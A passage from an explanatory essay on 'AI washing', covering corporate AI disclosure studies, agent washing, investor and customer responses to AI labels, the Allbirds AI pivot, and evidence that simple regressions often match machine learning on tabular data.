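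A passage counted as "operational" only if it named the company or one of its units, an AI technology and an application, and stated that the technology was in use or had been put in place. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would count, but a plan to build such a system would not. A small language model sorted the passages, and a person checked 1,000 of them. The model missed almost half of the operational passages, so Karasan used the checked sample to correct the totals.

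| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 | 6.3 times as many |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3 times as many |
| Operational share of AI passages | 25.8% | 13.5% | Roughly halved |

The number of passages in which companies reported how they used AI more than tripled, and their share fell only because other writing about AI grew faster. Karasan describes these reports as "diluted, not displaced". If companies had replaced them with general writing about AI, both their number and their share would have fallen.

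Of every 156 extra passages, about 139 were not about current use. The growth came mostly in a mixed category of general and uncertain statements, which includes discussion of risks and investments, while the share on plans stayed at about 6 or 7 per cent. For example, a bank that warns shareholders that criminals may use AI against it adds to the total without boasting. The lower share of passages on current use is therefore weak evidence of AI washing, and Karasan does not present it as evidence of that.

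In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while operational passages stayed at about 9. Operational passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Companies may have started talking about AI before they had any use of it to report and then partly caught up, though they may also have become more willing to describe systems they already had.

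The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because only one person did the checking, and a later AI-assisted review changed at least one entry in 68 of the first 200 passages. But the operational share falls by about half with or without the correction, and it also falls when annual reports are considered separately.

Karasan's study, unlike Li's, covers technology companies, but it measures only what companies disclose. If an insurer writes that it "uses AI to price policies", and the AI is a regression it has run since 1998, the study counts this as actual use. Some of the threefold rise in reported use could therefore be relabelling, and the filings alone can't show how much.

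### Agent washing

By 2025 vendors were also relabelling products as "agents", a newer term for AI that can run other programs as well as answer questions. In June of that year Gartner (2025) described "agent washing" as the rebranding of existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling AI agents were "real".

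Robotic process automation is software that repeats fixed steps on a screen, such as copying figures from an invoice into a spreadsheet. People usually write the steps, so selling it as an agent is relabelling in the strict sense. But many chatbots already run on large language models, so someone who buys one renamed as an agent does get AI, though not the kind advertised.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 6.5 per cent of the vendors were real. But the announcement gives no total, no list of the 130 and no test for telling a real agent from a false one, and the result depends heavily on the test. If an agent is any language model that can run a program and use the result, the phone company's old rule becomes part of an agent as soon as somebody adds a chatbot that can run it. A stricter test might require the system to plan many steps without help, and far fewer products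 would have passed it in mid-2025. Models and products have changed quickly since then, so the figure would be out of date even if the method were sound.

Gartner also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research and advice to companies choosing software, and the same announcement promotes a client report on avoiding failed agent projects and a series of conferences. Buyers who believe nearly all vendors are pretending have more reason to pay for that advice. The estimate may still be roughly right, since Gartner's analysts see many products, but outsiders cannot check it.

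In a later survey that Gartner (2025) reported in October, 45 per cent of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using vendors' agents said the agents fell short of the promised business performance. Half of the leaders also said their organisations lacked the technology and data needed to use agents. A real agent connected to bad customer records would disappoint its buyer as much as a renamed chatbot would, so the 45 per cent figure doesn't measure how common agent washing is.

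### The missing count

None of these studies measures how many products sold as AI are really rules or regressions, and there seems to be no published count. Elsayed's classifications include relabelling, but Elsayed does not estimate how often it happens. Suppose a software company sells the phone company's fitted regression as "AI churn prediction". The studies would classify that company as follows.

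| Study | How it would treat the vendor |
|---|---|
| MMC Ventures | Probably as a true AI company, since the website describes AI as central to the product |
| Li | Left out, as a technology company |
| Wen and Guo | Left out, as a software company |
| Karasan | As a company with AI in use, if it were in the S&P 500 and its filings mentioned using the product |
| Gartner | Unknown, since there is no published test |

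A proper count would start with products instead of companies. Researchers could list everything sold as AI in one category, such as lead scoring or fraud detection, draw a random sample and find out how each product works. They would need to report rules, hand-weighted scores, fitted regressions, tree models and neural networks separately, so that people who disagree about whether a regression is AI could each work out their own total. They would also need to note which products add a language model to an older program.

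The sample would not have to be large. If 30 per cent of 300 randomly chosen products were hand-written rules, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Finding out how each product works would be harder. One engineer's blog post was enough to classify Salesforce's 2019 score, but most vendors publish nothing so specific. Those with the most to hide would be the least likely to answer a questionnaire, so a survey that relied on volunteers would probably underestimate relabelling. Large customers, or regulators with the power to demand technical documents, are better placed to carry out the survey.

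## Why do companies call ordinary software AI?

Calling a product "AI" costs almost nothing and can raise what people will pay for it. Buyers and investors usually can't look inside the product, so they rely partly on the seller's word. Economists have a standard model of this situation, and researchers have tested parts of it using share prices and experiments.

### Claims that anyone can make

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can recognise able workers before hiring them. Every applicant will claim to be able, so the claim gives the employer no information. A degree can be informative even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. Less able applicants then don't get the degree, because the effort would outweigh the higher wage.

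Suppose one vendor offers a phone company a model that learns from its records, and another offers a fixed rule. The phone company would pay $100,000 for the first and $40,000 for the second, but the demonstrations look alike. Printing "AI-powered" on a brochure costs either vendor $1,000. If the phone company believed the brochure, the rule vendor would gain $59,000 by printing it. Both vendors therefore print it, which economists call pooling, and the brochures don't help the phone company tell the products apart. If it thinks half of such vendors sell a model that learns, it will pay either of them about $70,000.

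A harder test would distinguish the two vendors. Suppose the first vendor can run a three-month trial on the phone company's own data for $10,000, while the rule vendor would have to spend $80,000 building a learning model to pass. If being believed is worth $60,000 to either vendor, only the first will offer the trial, and the phone company can tell them apart without anyone agreeing on what "AI" means.

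When buyers can't tell rule-based software from a learning model, a vendor can lose money by describing its product accurately. For example, a vendor who advertises a "rule engine" might get $40,000, while a rival selling the same program with a vaguer brochure gets $70,000. Fines can discourage false claims, but a vendor selling a fitted regression can defend calling it AI by citing a textbook. If a learning model costs $80,000 to supply, its maker can't sell it for $70,000 without a loss and leaves the market. Buyers then expect only rule-based software and pay $40,000. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes this process using the example of used cars.

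Wen and Guo use both theories to explain AI washing, since an empty claim costs far less than real investment. In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju (2025) adds that AI's rapid change makes claims harder for outsiders to check.

In the phone company example, though, the buyer is not fooled on average, because he knows that some brochures make empty claims and pays a price that allows for it. If investors pay more for AI talk and regret it later, they are making a mistake that the simple model leaves out.

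### What investors reward

Li compared what American companies said about AI with the AI staff they employed, and also followed their share prices. When a company's talk score was one standard deviation higher, its shares did about 0.25 percentage points better than the market over the three days around an earnings announcement. (The paper's text gives this as 0.25 "basis point", a hundredth as much, but the size of the other estimates suggests that the unit is per cent.) By this estimate, the tyre maker whose executives said "machine learning" five times would gain about 0.4 percentage points compared with saying nothing, or about $4 million if the company were worth $1 billion. Employing more AI staff had no detectable effect on share prices over the same three days.

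The results table pairs each return with the previous quarter's talk score, so investors may have been responding more to a company's reputation for AI, or to news that followed the earlier call, than to the words they had just heard.

Over longer periods, AI staff mattered more. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI jobs, about 1.2 percentage points, was associated with returns about 25 percentage points higher over the next 270 days and a similar gain over 360. That is too large to credit to the staff alone. The average company had only 0.39 per cent of its jobs in AI, so few would have made such a jump. A company that expects a very good year can also afford to hire.

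Li counted talk about AI as empty if the company had no AI staff in the following four quarters. For companies with AI staff, one standard deviation more talk went with returns about 1.4 percentage points higher over 270 and 360 days. For empty talkers, the combined estimates put returns about 0.6 points lower over 270 days and 1.2 points lower over 360. The penalty was not significant at 180 days, and at 270 and 360 days it was significant only after Li adjusted for factors such as company size and profitability.

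These figures fit the idea that investors take months to notice empty talk, but unrelated business trouble could also explain them. Li identified the empty talkers from staff records for the year after the call, which overlaps with the period when the shares fell. If a tyre maker lost its biggest customer that year, it would stop hiring and its shares would drop, whatever its executives had said about AI.

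The delay matters less to an executive who can benefit from a higher share price now. Li measured how many dollars each chief executive gained when the company's shares rose by 1 per cent. A chief executive with $40 million in shares gains $400,000, and a rise of 0.25 per cent is worth $100,000 on paper. Li then compared the fifth of companies where this sum was largest with the fifth where it was smallest. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the fifth with the largest sums, while AI staffing rose by at most 0.07 standard deviations more. The two groups moved together in the year before the release, which makes it less likely that an older trend explains the difference. Chief executives with the most money at stake tend to run larger companies, which may also have had more AI projects to talk about. Li adjusted for size, but that may not remove the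 whole difference.

#### Delayed reversals in China

Wen and Guo found a similar pattern, with larger effects, among companies listed in mainland China. Each additional standard deviation of AI talk was associated with a gain of about 1.2 percentage points over the seven days around an earnings announcement. After 180 days, the gain from talk alone was too small to distinguish from zero. Companies that combined heavy talk with low investment did about 7.4 points worse for each standard deviation of talk.

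The timing is uncertain, because the paper's introduction describes gains lasting three to six months and losses over the following six, while its tables cover seven and 180 days. Wen and Guo also used investment over the next year to decide which companies were AI washing, so they have the same problem as Li with companies that just had a bad year.

Their shareholder data help explain who pays the higher price. Funds that trade quickly bought more shares in companies that talked more about AI, and bought even more when the talk was empty. Long-term funds reduced their stakes in companies whose talk was empty. Li found a similar pattern in the United States among 98 fund portfolios that invest in AI. These funds were more likely to own companies with more AI staff and slightly more likely to own companies that talked more about AI, but the second effect disappeared when the talk was empty.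 A company could therefore profit from empty talk for a while even if the most careful investors saw through it.

Wen and Guo also looked at what the same Chinese companies had written between 2017 and 2021. Those that later promoted AI without investing in it had also been unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse, and had not followed up on those either. This suggests a habit of adopting fashionable names, which would be hard to explain as a sincere but unlucky bet on AI.

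#### Research language and buzzwords

*Research in Commotion* (Soto, 2025), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board, measured how closely companies' remarks on earnings calls resembled computer science research. A program turned the text of each call, and the summaries of the most cited research papers of the previous three years, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A company scored higher when the two lists were closer. Soto also counted how often the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" came up.

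Across 4,589 companies, a research score one standard deviation higher was associated with a one-day gain of 0.24 percentage points. The gain persisted after 30 days but was gone by 60. The number of buzzwords made no significant difference. Soto concludes that investors value substance over hype, which seems to contradict Li's finding that companies benefit from talking about AI.

Li's talk score already leaves out most casual mentions of AI. An executive who describes a project in detail would score well on both Li's and Soto's measures, even if the project never happened. Soto's score is also based on words, so a company could raise it by borrowing sentences from a research paper, which takes little more effort than saying "AI" twice.

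Soto has some evidence that the detailed talk was sincere. Spending on buildings and equipment grew about one percentage point faster for roughly a year after a company's score rose, though employment and sales per worker did not change. Li found that companies did not hire more AI workers after talking more about AI, but the two results are compatible if companies that talk seriously about AI spend on computers or systems bought from other firms.

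#### The premium for start-ups

For start-ups, the possible gain is in funding rounds rather than share price. The most quoted figure comes from MMC Ventures, which reported in 2019 that European start-ups in AI attracted 15 to 50 per cent more money in their rounds than other technology companies. Later accounts describe this as the gain from using the word. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), for example, cite the range in *AI-washing* as the extra investment that start-ups get if they mention "AI".

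The comparison doesn't show that the AI label itself helped companies raise more money. Start-ups with real AI products were among those that raised more, and they may have needed more, since skilled staff and computing power are expensive. To measure the label's effect, researchers would have to send investors identical pitches with and without it. The figures are also dated, because they predate ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed. Still, a founder in 2019 who read that AI companies raised up to 50% more had an obvious reason not to correct a database that listed the company under AI.

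### A new name for the whole company

Some companies change their names to match the fashion. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-style names, mostly ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. Over the ten days around each announcement, the companies' shares gained on average about 74 per cent more than would otherwise have been expected. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. The researchers attributed it to investor mania for any link to the internet.

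They found no reversal in the months that followed, but internet shares did not collapse until 2000. After that, investors rewarded companies for removing the dot-com name, as they had earlier rewarded companies for adding it. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005), in *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn*, found that companies that dropped the name gained about 64 per cent over the 60 days around the announcement.

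Relabelling also happened with blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin. In December 2017 Long Island Iced Tea, a drinks company, renamed itself Long Blockchain. Its shares closed up more than 180 per cent, and it lost its stock-exchange listing within months. Roytburg (2026) recalled the case in Fortune when a shoe company made a similar move.

Allbirds made wool trainers that were popular in Silicon Valley. It joined the Nasdaq in 2021 at a value of more than $3 billion, but its shares then lost about 99 per cent of their value. By spring 2026 it had agreed to sell its shoe business to American Exchange Group, a brand-management company, for $39 million. On 15 April it announced that it would become NewBird AI and rent out the specialised chips that AI models run on, a field in which it had "no history whatsoever" (Fortune, 2026). An unnamed institutional investor had agreed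 to provide $50 million.

Allbirds was worth about $21 million the day before, according to Capital Brief. On Wednesday its shares rose by 600 per cent or more, and Barchart put the company's value at $148 million. The $127 million increase was about two and a half times what Allbirds had arranged to raise. By noon on Thursday the shares had fallen around 30 per cent, CBS News reported in *Allbirds says it's ditching footwear and pivoting to become an AI company*.

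In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird. It hired a former executive of Amazon's cloud business to run it and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it still had no customers or data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*. Stockopedia lists headlines about the shares jumping again on that news and dropping when the company planned to sell $50 million of new stock. Upstox's *Smartbird Share Price* (2026) lists the shares at $1.06 on 21 November, after a high of $24 earlier in the year. They had cost about $2.49 just before the April AI announcement, by The American Bazaar's account, so someone who bought then and held on had lost more than half the money.

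McGraw Hill's *Allbirds Laces up to Take on AI in Dramatic Pivot* (2026), a case study for business students, uses the company's pivot to introduce AI washing. The pivot fits the term loosely, because the announcement made clear that Allbirds was starting from nothing. The company did not claim that its shoes used AI or that it already had an AI business. The case is more useful as evidence about investors. Spence's model depends on buyers being unable to see what they are getting, but Allbirds hid hardly anything. Some investors probably expected to sell within hours to somebody more enthusiastic. If so, a company can profit from the word "AI" even when nobody believes it.

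Allbirds is an extreme case that does not show what usually happens, and journalists rarely write about name changes that investors ignore. Allbirds was also worth only $21 million when it made the announcement, so a few million dollars of buying could move its share price a lot. Li's figure of a quarter of a percentage point is a better guide for a typical large company.

### Keeping up with rivals

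A company may also exaggerate because its competitors are ahead. Ju measured "technological peer pressure" by dividing competitors' research spending over the previous five years by the company's own, giving more weight to competitors with similar products. Ju measured exaggeration as the gap between the company's decile ranks for AI talk and AI staff within its peer group.

More pressure could widen or narrow the gap between a company's AI talk and its AI investment. The company might boast to impress investors or discourage new competitors, or it might stay quiet so that rivals can't copy its plans. Ju found that an increase of one standard deviation in pressure widened the gap by an average of 0.784 of a rank, about 15 per cent of the gap's standard deviation. Companies under pressure did invest more in AI, but their talk grew faster than their investment.

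A company that spends little on research will score as under pressure, because Ju's measure divides by the company's own research spending, and it will probably have few AI staff as well. To get around this problem, Ju used the research tax credits that American states give. A credit in another state makes a competitor there spend more without changing the company's own costs. The result held when Ju used only the part of the pressure that came from these credits.

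The effect was stronger among both the leaders and the laggards in AI investment. Laggards have the more obvious motive, which is to hide how little they have invested. Ju suggests that leaders exaggerate to scare off newcomers and to steer industry standards towards what they do well. Ju also proposes that managers may convince themselves that the claim will attract the money they need to make it true. That may be so for some founders, but the data cover only what companies said and whom they employed, so they can't show what managers believed.

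### What the word does to customers

Share prices show how investors respond to AI claims, but most relabelled software is sold to users. Experiments that change only whether a product is called AI have had mixed results.

Langer and colleagues found that people's trust in a decision system depended on what it was called, but their participants only judged a description and did not have to buy anything. Mentioning artificial intelligence can make people less willing to buy a product. *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" Technology in Product and Service Descriptions on Purchase Intentions* (Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu, 2024) reports a series of experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that only one version mentioned artificial intelligence. The group that saw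 the term was less likely to say it would buy the television. The researchers traced this to lower emotional trust, and the effect was stronger for products that people thought risky, such as medical devices and financial services.

Users may expect more from a product labelled AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch et al., 2023) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles and were told that an AI system was adapting the task to help them. No such system existed, and the puzzles were equally hard throughout. People who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and still believed it after finishing. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though that could be because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

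In *"AI Enhances Our Performance, I Have No Doubt This One Will Do the Same"* (2024), Agnes Kloft and colleagues told some participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI would make them perform worse. Participants still expected the AI, which did not exist, to help them. A company that relabels its rule engine as AI could therefore receive sincere praise for an improvement that never happened.

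#### Boasting and hiding

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla tested how people react to learning that a company lied, which none of those experiments did. Each of their 401 American participants read that a fictitious health insurer said it used AI, or said it did not. Participants then read a scenario in which they had fallen ill some months later and received less cover than expected, and learned whether the insurer had in fact used AI to calculate the cover. Finally, they rated the company from 1 to 7.

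| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the company | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

The researchers compared each company that lied with the honest company that had said the same thing. Hiding AI lowered attitudes by 1.27 points (0.97 standard deviations, a large effect). Boasting about it lowered them by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that customers punish denial much more than exaggeration, perhaps because people now expect companies to exaggerate about AI.

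A company with ordinary software, however, has to choose between claiming AI and admitting that it has none. The insurer that boasted scored 2.44, and the one that admitted having no AI scored 3.39. By this comparison, boasting lowered the company's score by almost a full point, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The gap between the two lies was much smaller, at 0.32 points. The researchers did not test either difference.

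The four scores could also have a simpler explanation, which is that people dislike any use of AI in their health insurance. The three insurers that claimed to use AI or did use it all scored between 2.1 and 2.5, and only the one that did neither scored higher. Some of the anger at hidden AI may therefore be anger at AI deciding how much of a hospital bill to pay.

#### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things. Langer and colleagues asked what people thought of a system, Cicek and colleagues asked whether people would buy a product, and the placebo studies measured how well people expected to perform with a tool that seemed meant to help them. Someone could think an AI television more sophisticated than an ordinary one and still not want to buy it. People also had more to lose with the health insurer than with a word puzzle, and the insurer's AI served the company's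 interests.

In the insurance experiment, everyone learned the truth at the worst moment. A phone company that buys a rule relabelled as AI may never discover how it works, and if it does, the vendor can argue that rules are a kind of AI. The insurer had no such defence, because the scenario stated that it had used no AI. The penalty for relabelling is therefore probably smaller, and later, than the penalty for a lie that is discovered.

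Nearly all the participants in the experiments were members of the public, but businesses buy much of the relabelled software. A manager whose boss has asked for an AI strategy has a reason to prefer software labelled AI, whatever it does. The experiments did not cover that situation.

The market evidence and the experiments are compatible, because a company can address investors and customers separately. A television maker's chief executive can discuss AI at length on an earnings call while the company advertises only a sharper picture on the box.

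## Does the AI label tell a buyer how well a product works?

For many business products, a weighted sum gives answers at least as good as real AI would, or only slightly worse. Buyers who discover that an "AI" product is a weighted sum may still feel cheated, partly because they assume that real AI would have done better. Psychologists were comparing simple formulas with human experts in 1954, a year before the term "artificial intelligence" appeared, and researchers have since compared such formulas with far more complicated models. Which method does better depends mainly on the kind of data and on how predictable the outcome is, and a buyer can't learn either from the AI label.

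### Simple formulas and expert judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing trained professionals with statistical formulas at predicting the same outcomes from the same information. The formulas did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that formulas did better even when nobody had fitted their weights to data.

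In one of Dawes's examples, University of Oregon staff rated 111 psychology graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, though only 23 students had comparable committee ratings. A regression using an entrance-test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college reached 0.38 on students held back from the fitting. Dawes then put the three inputs on a common scale and simply added them up, and the total reached 0.48.

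Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones because a regression fitted to a small group also fits chance patterns in that group. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per input before they predict better than equal weights for new people. The exact weights also matter less than one might think. If two inputs are unrelated, a score that doubles the first and a score that doubles the second still have a correlation of 0.80.

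In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, their predictions were correct for 74 per cent of the firms. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were correct for 80 per cent, and only nine of the officers did better.

Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them, so people should pick the inputs and let a formula combine them. A study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, fits this well. Specialists recorded the features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

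A simple formula with a correlation of 0.48 still leaves most of the differences between students unexplained. Adding up inputs also works only if a higher value of each one changes the likely outcome in the same direction for everyone. That was not true at the phone company, where punctual old customers and late-paying new ones both left. Still, Dawes's results are a good reason not to dismiss a product like Salesforce's 2019 score just because specialists picked its weights. Those weights may have ranked sales leads almost as well as fitted ones would have, but only a trial could show whether they did.

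### More complex models against simple baselines

Machine learning should be harder for a weighted sum to outperform than an admissions committee, because it can find patterns that the sum misses. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers compared complex tools in criminal justice, social science and medicine with baselines, which are simple methods that show how much the complexity adds.

American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It dates from 1998 and has assessed more than a million people. Defendants answer 137 questions, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs, and the program returns scores from 1 to 10, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes. The owner keeps the formula secret, so according to *Psychological AI*, outsiders do not know whether it is an ordinary linear regression.

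Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested COMPAS on defendants from Broward County, Florida. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to guess whether 50 defendants would reoffend, based on short descriptions giving age, sex, charge and criminal record. Participants learned after every guess whether it was right. Individuals were right 62 per cent of the time on average. Majority votes were right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression using only age and number of previous convictions. It performed almost identically to COMPAS in accuracy and bias, as Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports.

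Comparing two inputs with 137 is a little unfair to COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the answers count towards the risk score, and that probation staff use the rest to plan treatment and supervision. They also argue that the participants had an advantage, because Dressel and Farid gave them only relevant facts and trained them with feedback. Judges have to pick the relevant facts out of a thick file and rarely learn how a case turned out.

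Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested this objection with 645 participants. They got nearly the same result when they copied the original conditions, but people did worse than the formulas in all three other sets of cases they tried. In one set, where only 11 per cent of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, participants with feedback 83 per cent, and those without it 60 per cent.

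Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, found that the crowd's guesses were also much less well calibrated than the fitted models' predictions. If a well-calibrated score gives a hundred people a 70 per cent risk, about 70 of them should reoffend. Bansak treated the share of participants who predicted a new crime as the crowd's probability and found it overconfident at both ends of the scale.

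These replies give good reason to prefer formulas to untrained people, but little reason to prefer complex formulas to simple ones. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for comparison, and it did as well as COMPAS or slightly better. Bansak found that boosted trees were only slightly better calibrated than logistic regression.

A simpler score would be easier to inspect, though not necessarily fairer. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts a 2016 finding by the news organisation ProPublica that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated higher risk. The online participants' guesses showed racial disparities too. Holsinger and colleagues reply that if two groups have different rates of rearrest, a score that means the same thing for both must make different kinds of error in each. This applies to a two-variable formula as well as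 a secret one.

#### Thousands of variables, four variables

The COMPAS comparison doesn't show whether better data and methods would have predicted better. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested both with 160 research teams. The teams received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest to score the predictions.

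The score was 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average for everyone. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect. The best teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The baseline was a regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It scored only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others.

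The same results would have looked impressive if measured by accuracy. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6 per cent of the families used for fitting had been evicted, so a program that answered "no eviction" for every family would have been 94 per cent accurate.

The conditions of the contest may partly explain machine learning's poor results. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, a poor ratio for any flexible method, and the contest took place in 2017, so newer methods were not tested. But Salganik and colleagues found that even the two most different sets of predictions for an outcome were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. If the method had been the problem, some of the 160 teams should have done much better than the rest.

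#### Regression in medicine

A single comparison could be a fluke. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 medical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning, which it defined to include decision trees, forests and neural networks. Most of the studies used AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed a disease than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

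The reviewers checked 282 comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression for signs of bias, such as testing a model on the same patients used to build it or giving the two methods different inputs. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was clearly ahead. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, machine learning would average about 0.85 in the higher-risk comparisons and 0.80, give or take roughly 0.03, in the low-risk ones.

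The review's scope was narrow, although it is now quoted as if it had settled the question. Half the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and the most common "machine learning" method was a single decision tree, which did worse than all the others. The reviewers also left out models that analyze images or signals.

### Tables in 2025 and 2026

The complex methods have since improved and now often beat regression on data in tables, usually by a modest amount. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) summarises 104 results from medical prediction. Logistic regression typically has an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, random forests 0.81 to 0.84, boosted trees 0.83 to 0.87 and neural networks 0.84 to 0.88. The figures come from different diseases and patients, so they do not isolate the effect of the method, but they suggest that gains shrink as models become more complex.

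The most important newcomers are pretrained models for tables, such as TabPFN. Its developers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, it can predict the outcomes of new cases without further training. The phone company could paste in the records of a few thousand past customers and get a probability for Ana in seconds. TabPFN is clearly modern AI, so if the label were a guide to quality, it should beat the older methods everywhere.

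The AI label does not tell a buyer how well a product works. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN on 3,030 public tables, from finance to physical science, and found that none consistently performed best. They used standard settings throughout, and tested TabPFN on only 1,815 of the tables because it was built for at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They did not include a linear model, so the results do not show how these complex methods compare with regression.

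The pretrained models are changing quickly. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) names TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 as the current leaders among them, and describes CatBoost, a boosted-tree program released in the 2010s, as very strong without tuning. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) reports that pretrained models are rapidly catching up with boosted trees on hospital data, but that none consistently beats boosted trees on a large set of intensive-care records. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (2026), pretrained models help most with noisy, varied data that has many columns, and less where classical methods already do well.

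The gap between the newest models and plain regression varies a lot between problems. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.82 and logistic regression 0.73 on the same ten inputs. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, a study of 78 patients with bleeding around the brain, logistic regression reached 0.881 and boosted trees 0.885. That is too few patients to detect a difference smaller than about 0.03, so the study does not prove the two methods equal.

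Complex methods can also perform much worse. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of models that predict when a stroke treatment will fail, reports an average AUC of 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine-learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models with the highest and lowest AUCs both used machine learning, so knowing only that a tool was "real AI" would not have told a buyer how well it worked.

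Language models can work on tables too. In *TabLLM* (2023), Stefan Hegselmann and colleagues turned each row into a sentence and used a language model to classify it. This worked well when there were very few past cases to learn from, because the model had already learned something about what the columns meant, but boosted trees caught up once they had more data. A language model's biggest contribution may be to supply new columns. For example, it could rate how angry Ana's emails are, which might improve the phone company's forecast more than a more sophisticated formula would.

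### Text and images

Simple models do much worse than neural networks on raw images. When Yann LeCun and colleagues compared ways of reading handwritten digits in 1998, a linear classifier, which gives each pixel a fixed weight, misread 12 per cent of the test digits, while their layered neural network misread fewer than 1 per cent. In the 2012 contest that AlexNet won, competitors had five guesses to name the object in each photograph. AlexNet, a neural network, failed on about 15 per cent of the photographs, and the runner-up, which gave features designed by people to simpler classifiers, failed on about 26 per cent.

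Dawes's explanation for why simple formulas succeed also explains why they fail here. In a table, people have already done the hard part by deciding to record late payments and months as a customer. Each column means the same thing in every row, and more late payments is nearly always a bad sign. One pixel means nothing on its own, and moving the camera slightly changes every pixel, so a method that learns its own features has a large advantage on images. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that methods that succeed on text and images do not simply carry over to tables, because tables mix different kinds of data, have gaps and lack a natural order.

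With text, how much newer methods help depends on the job. In 2012 Sida Wang and Christopher Manning used a linear model to sort film reviews into positive and negative from counts of words and word pairs, and it was right 91 per cent of the time. Large pretrained networks later passed 96 per cent. That cuts the errors by more than half, but it might not matter to a cinema chain that wants a rough idea of what people thought. A linear model like theirs can't translate a review, summarise it or answer a question about it.

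Whether software contains a modern neural network therefore matters a great deal if it reads X-rays or contracts, and much less if it scores sales leads. The close results on tables are also weak evidence about how capable the strongest AI systems are, because a table of past customers gives those systems little chance to use their abilities with language, images and code.

### Predicting what people will do

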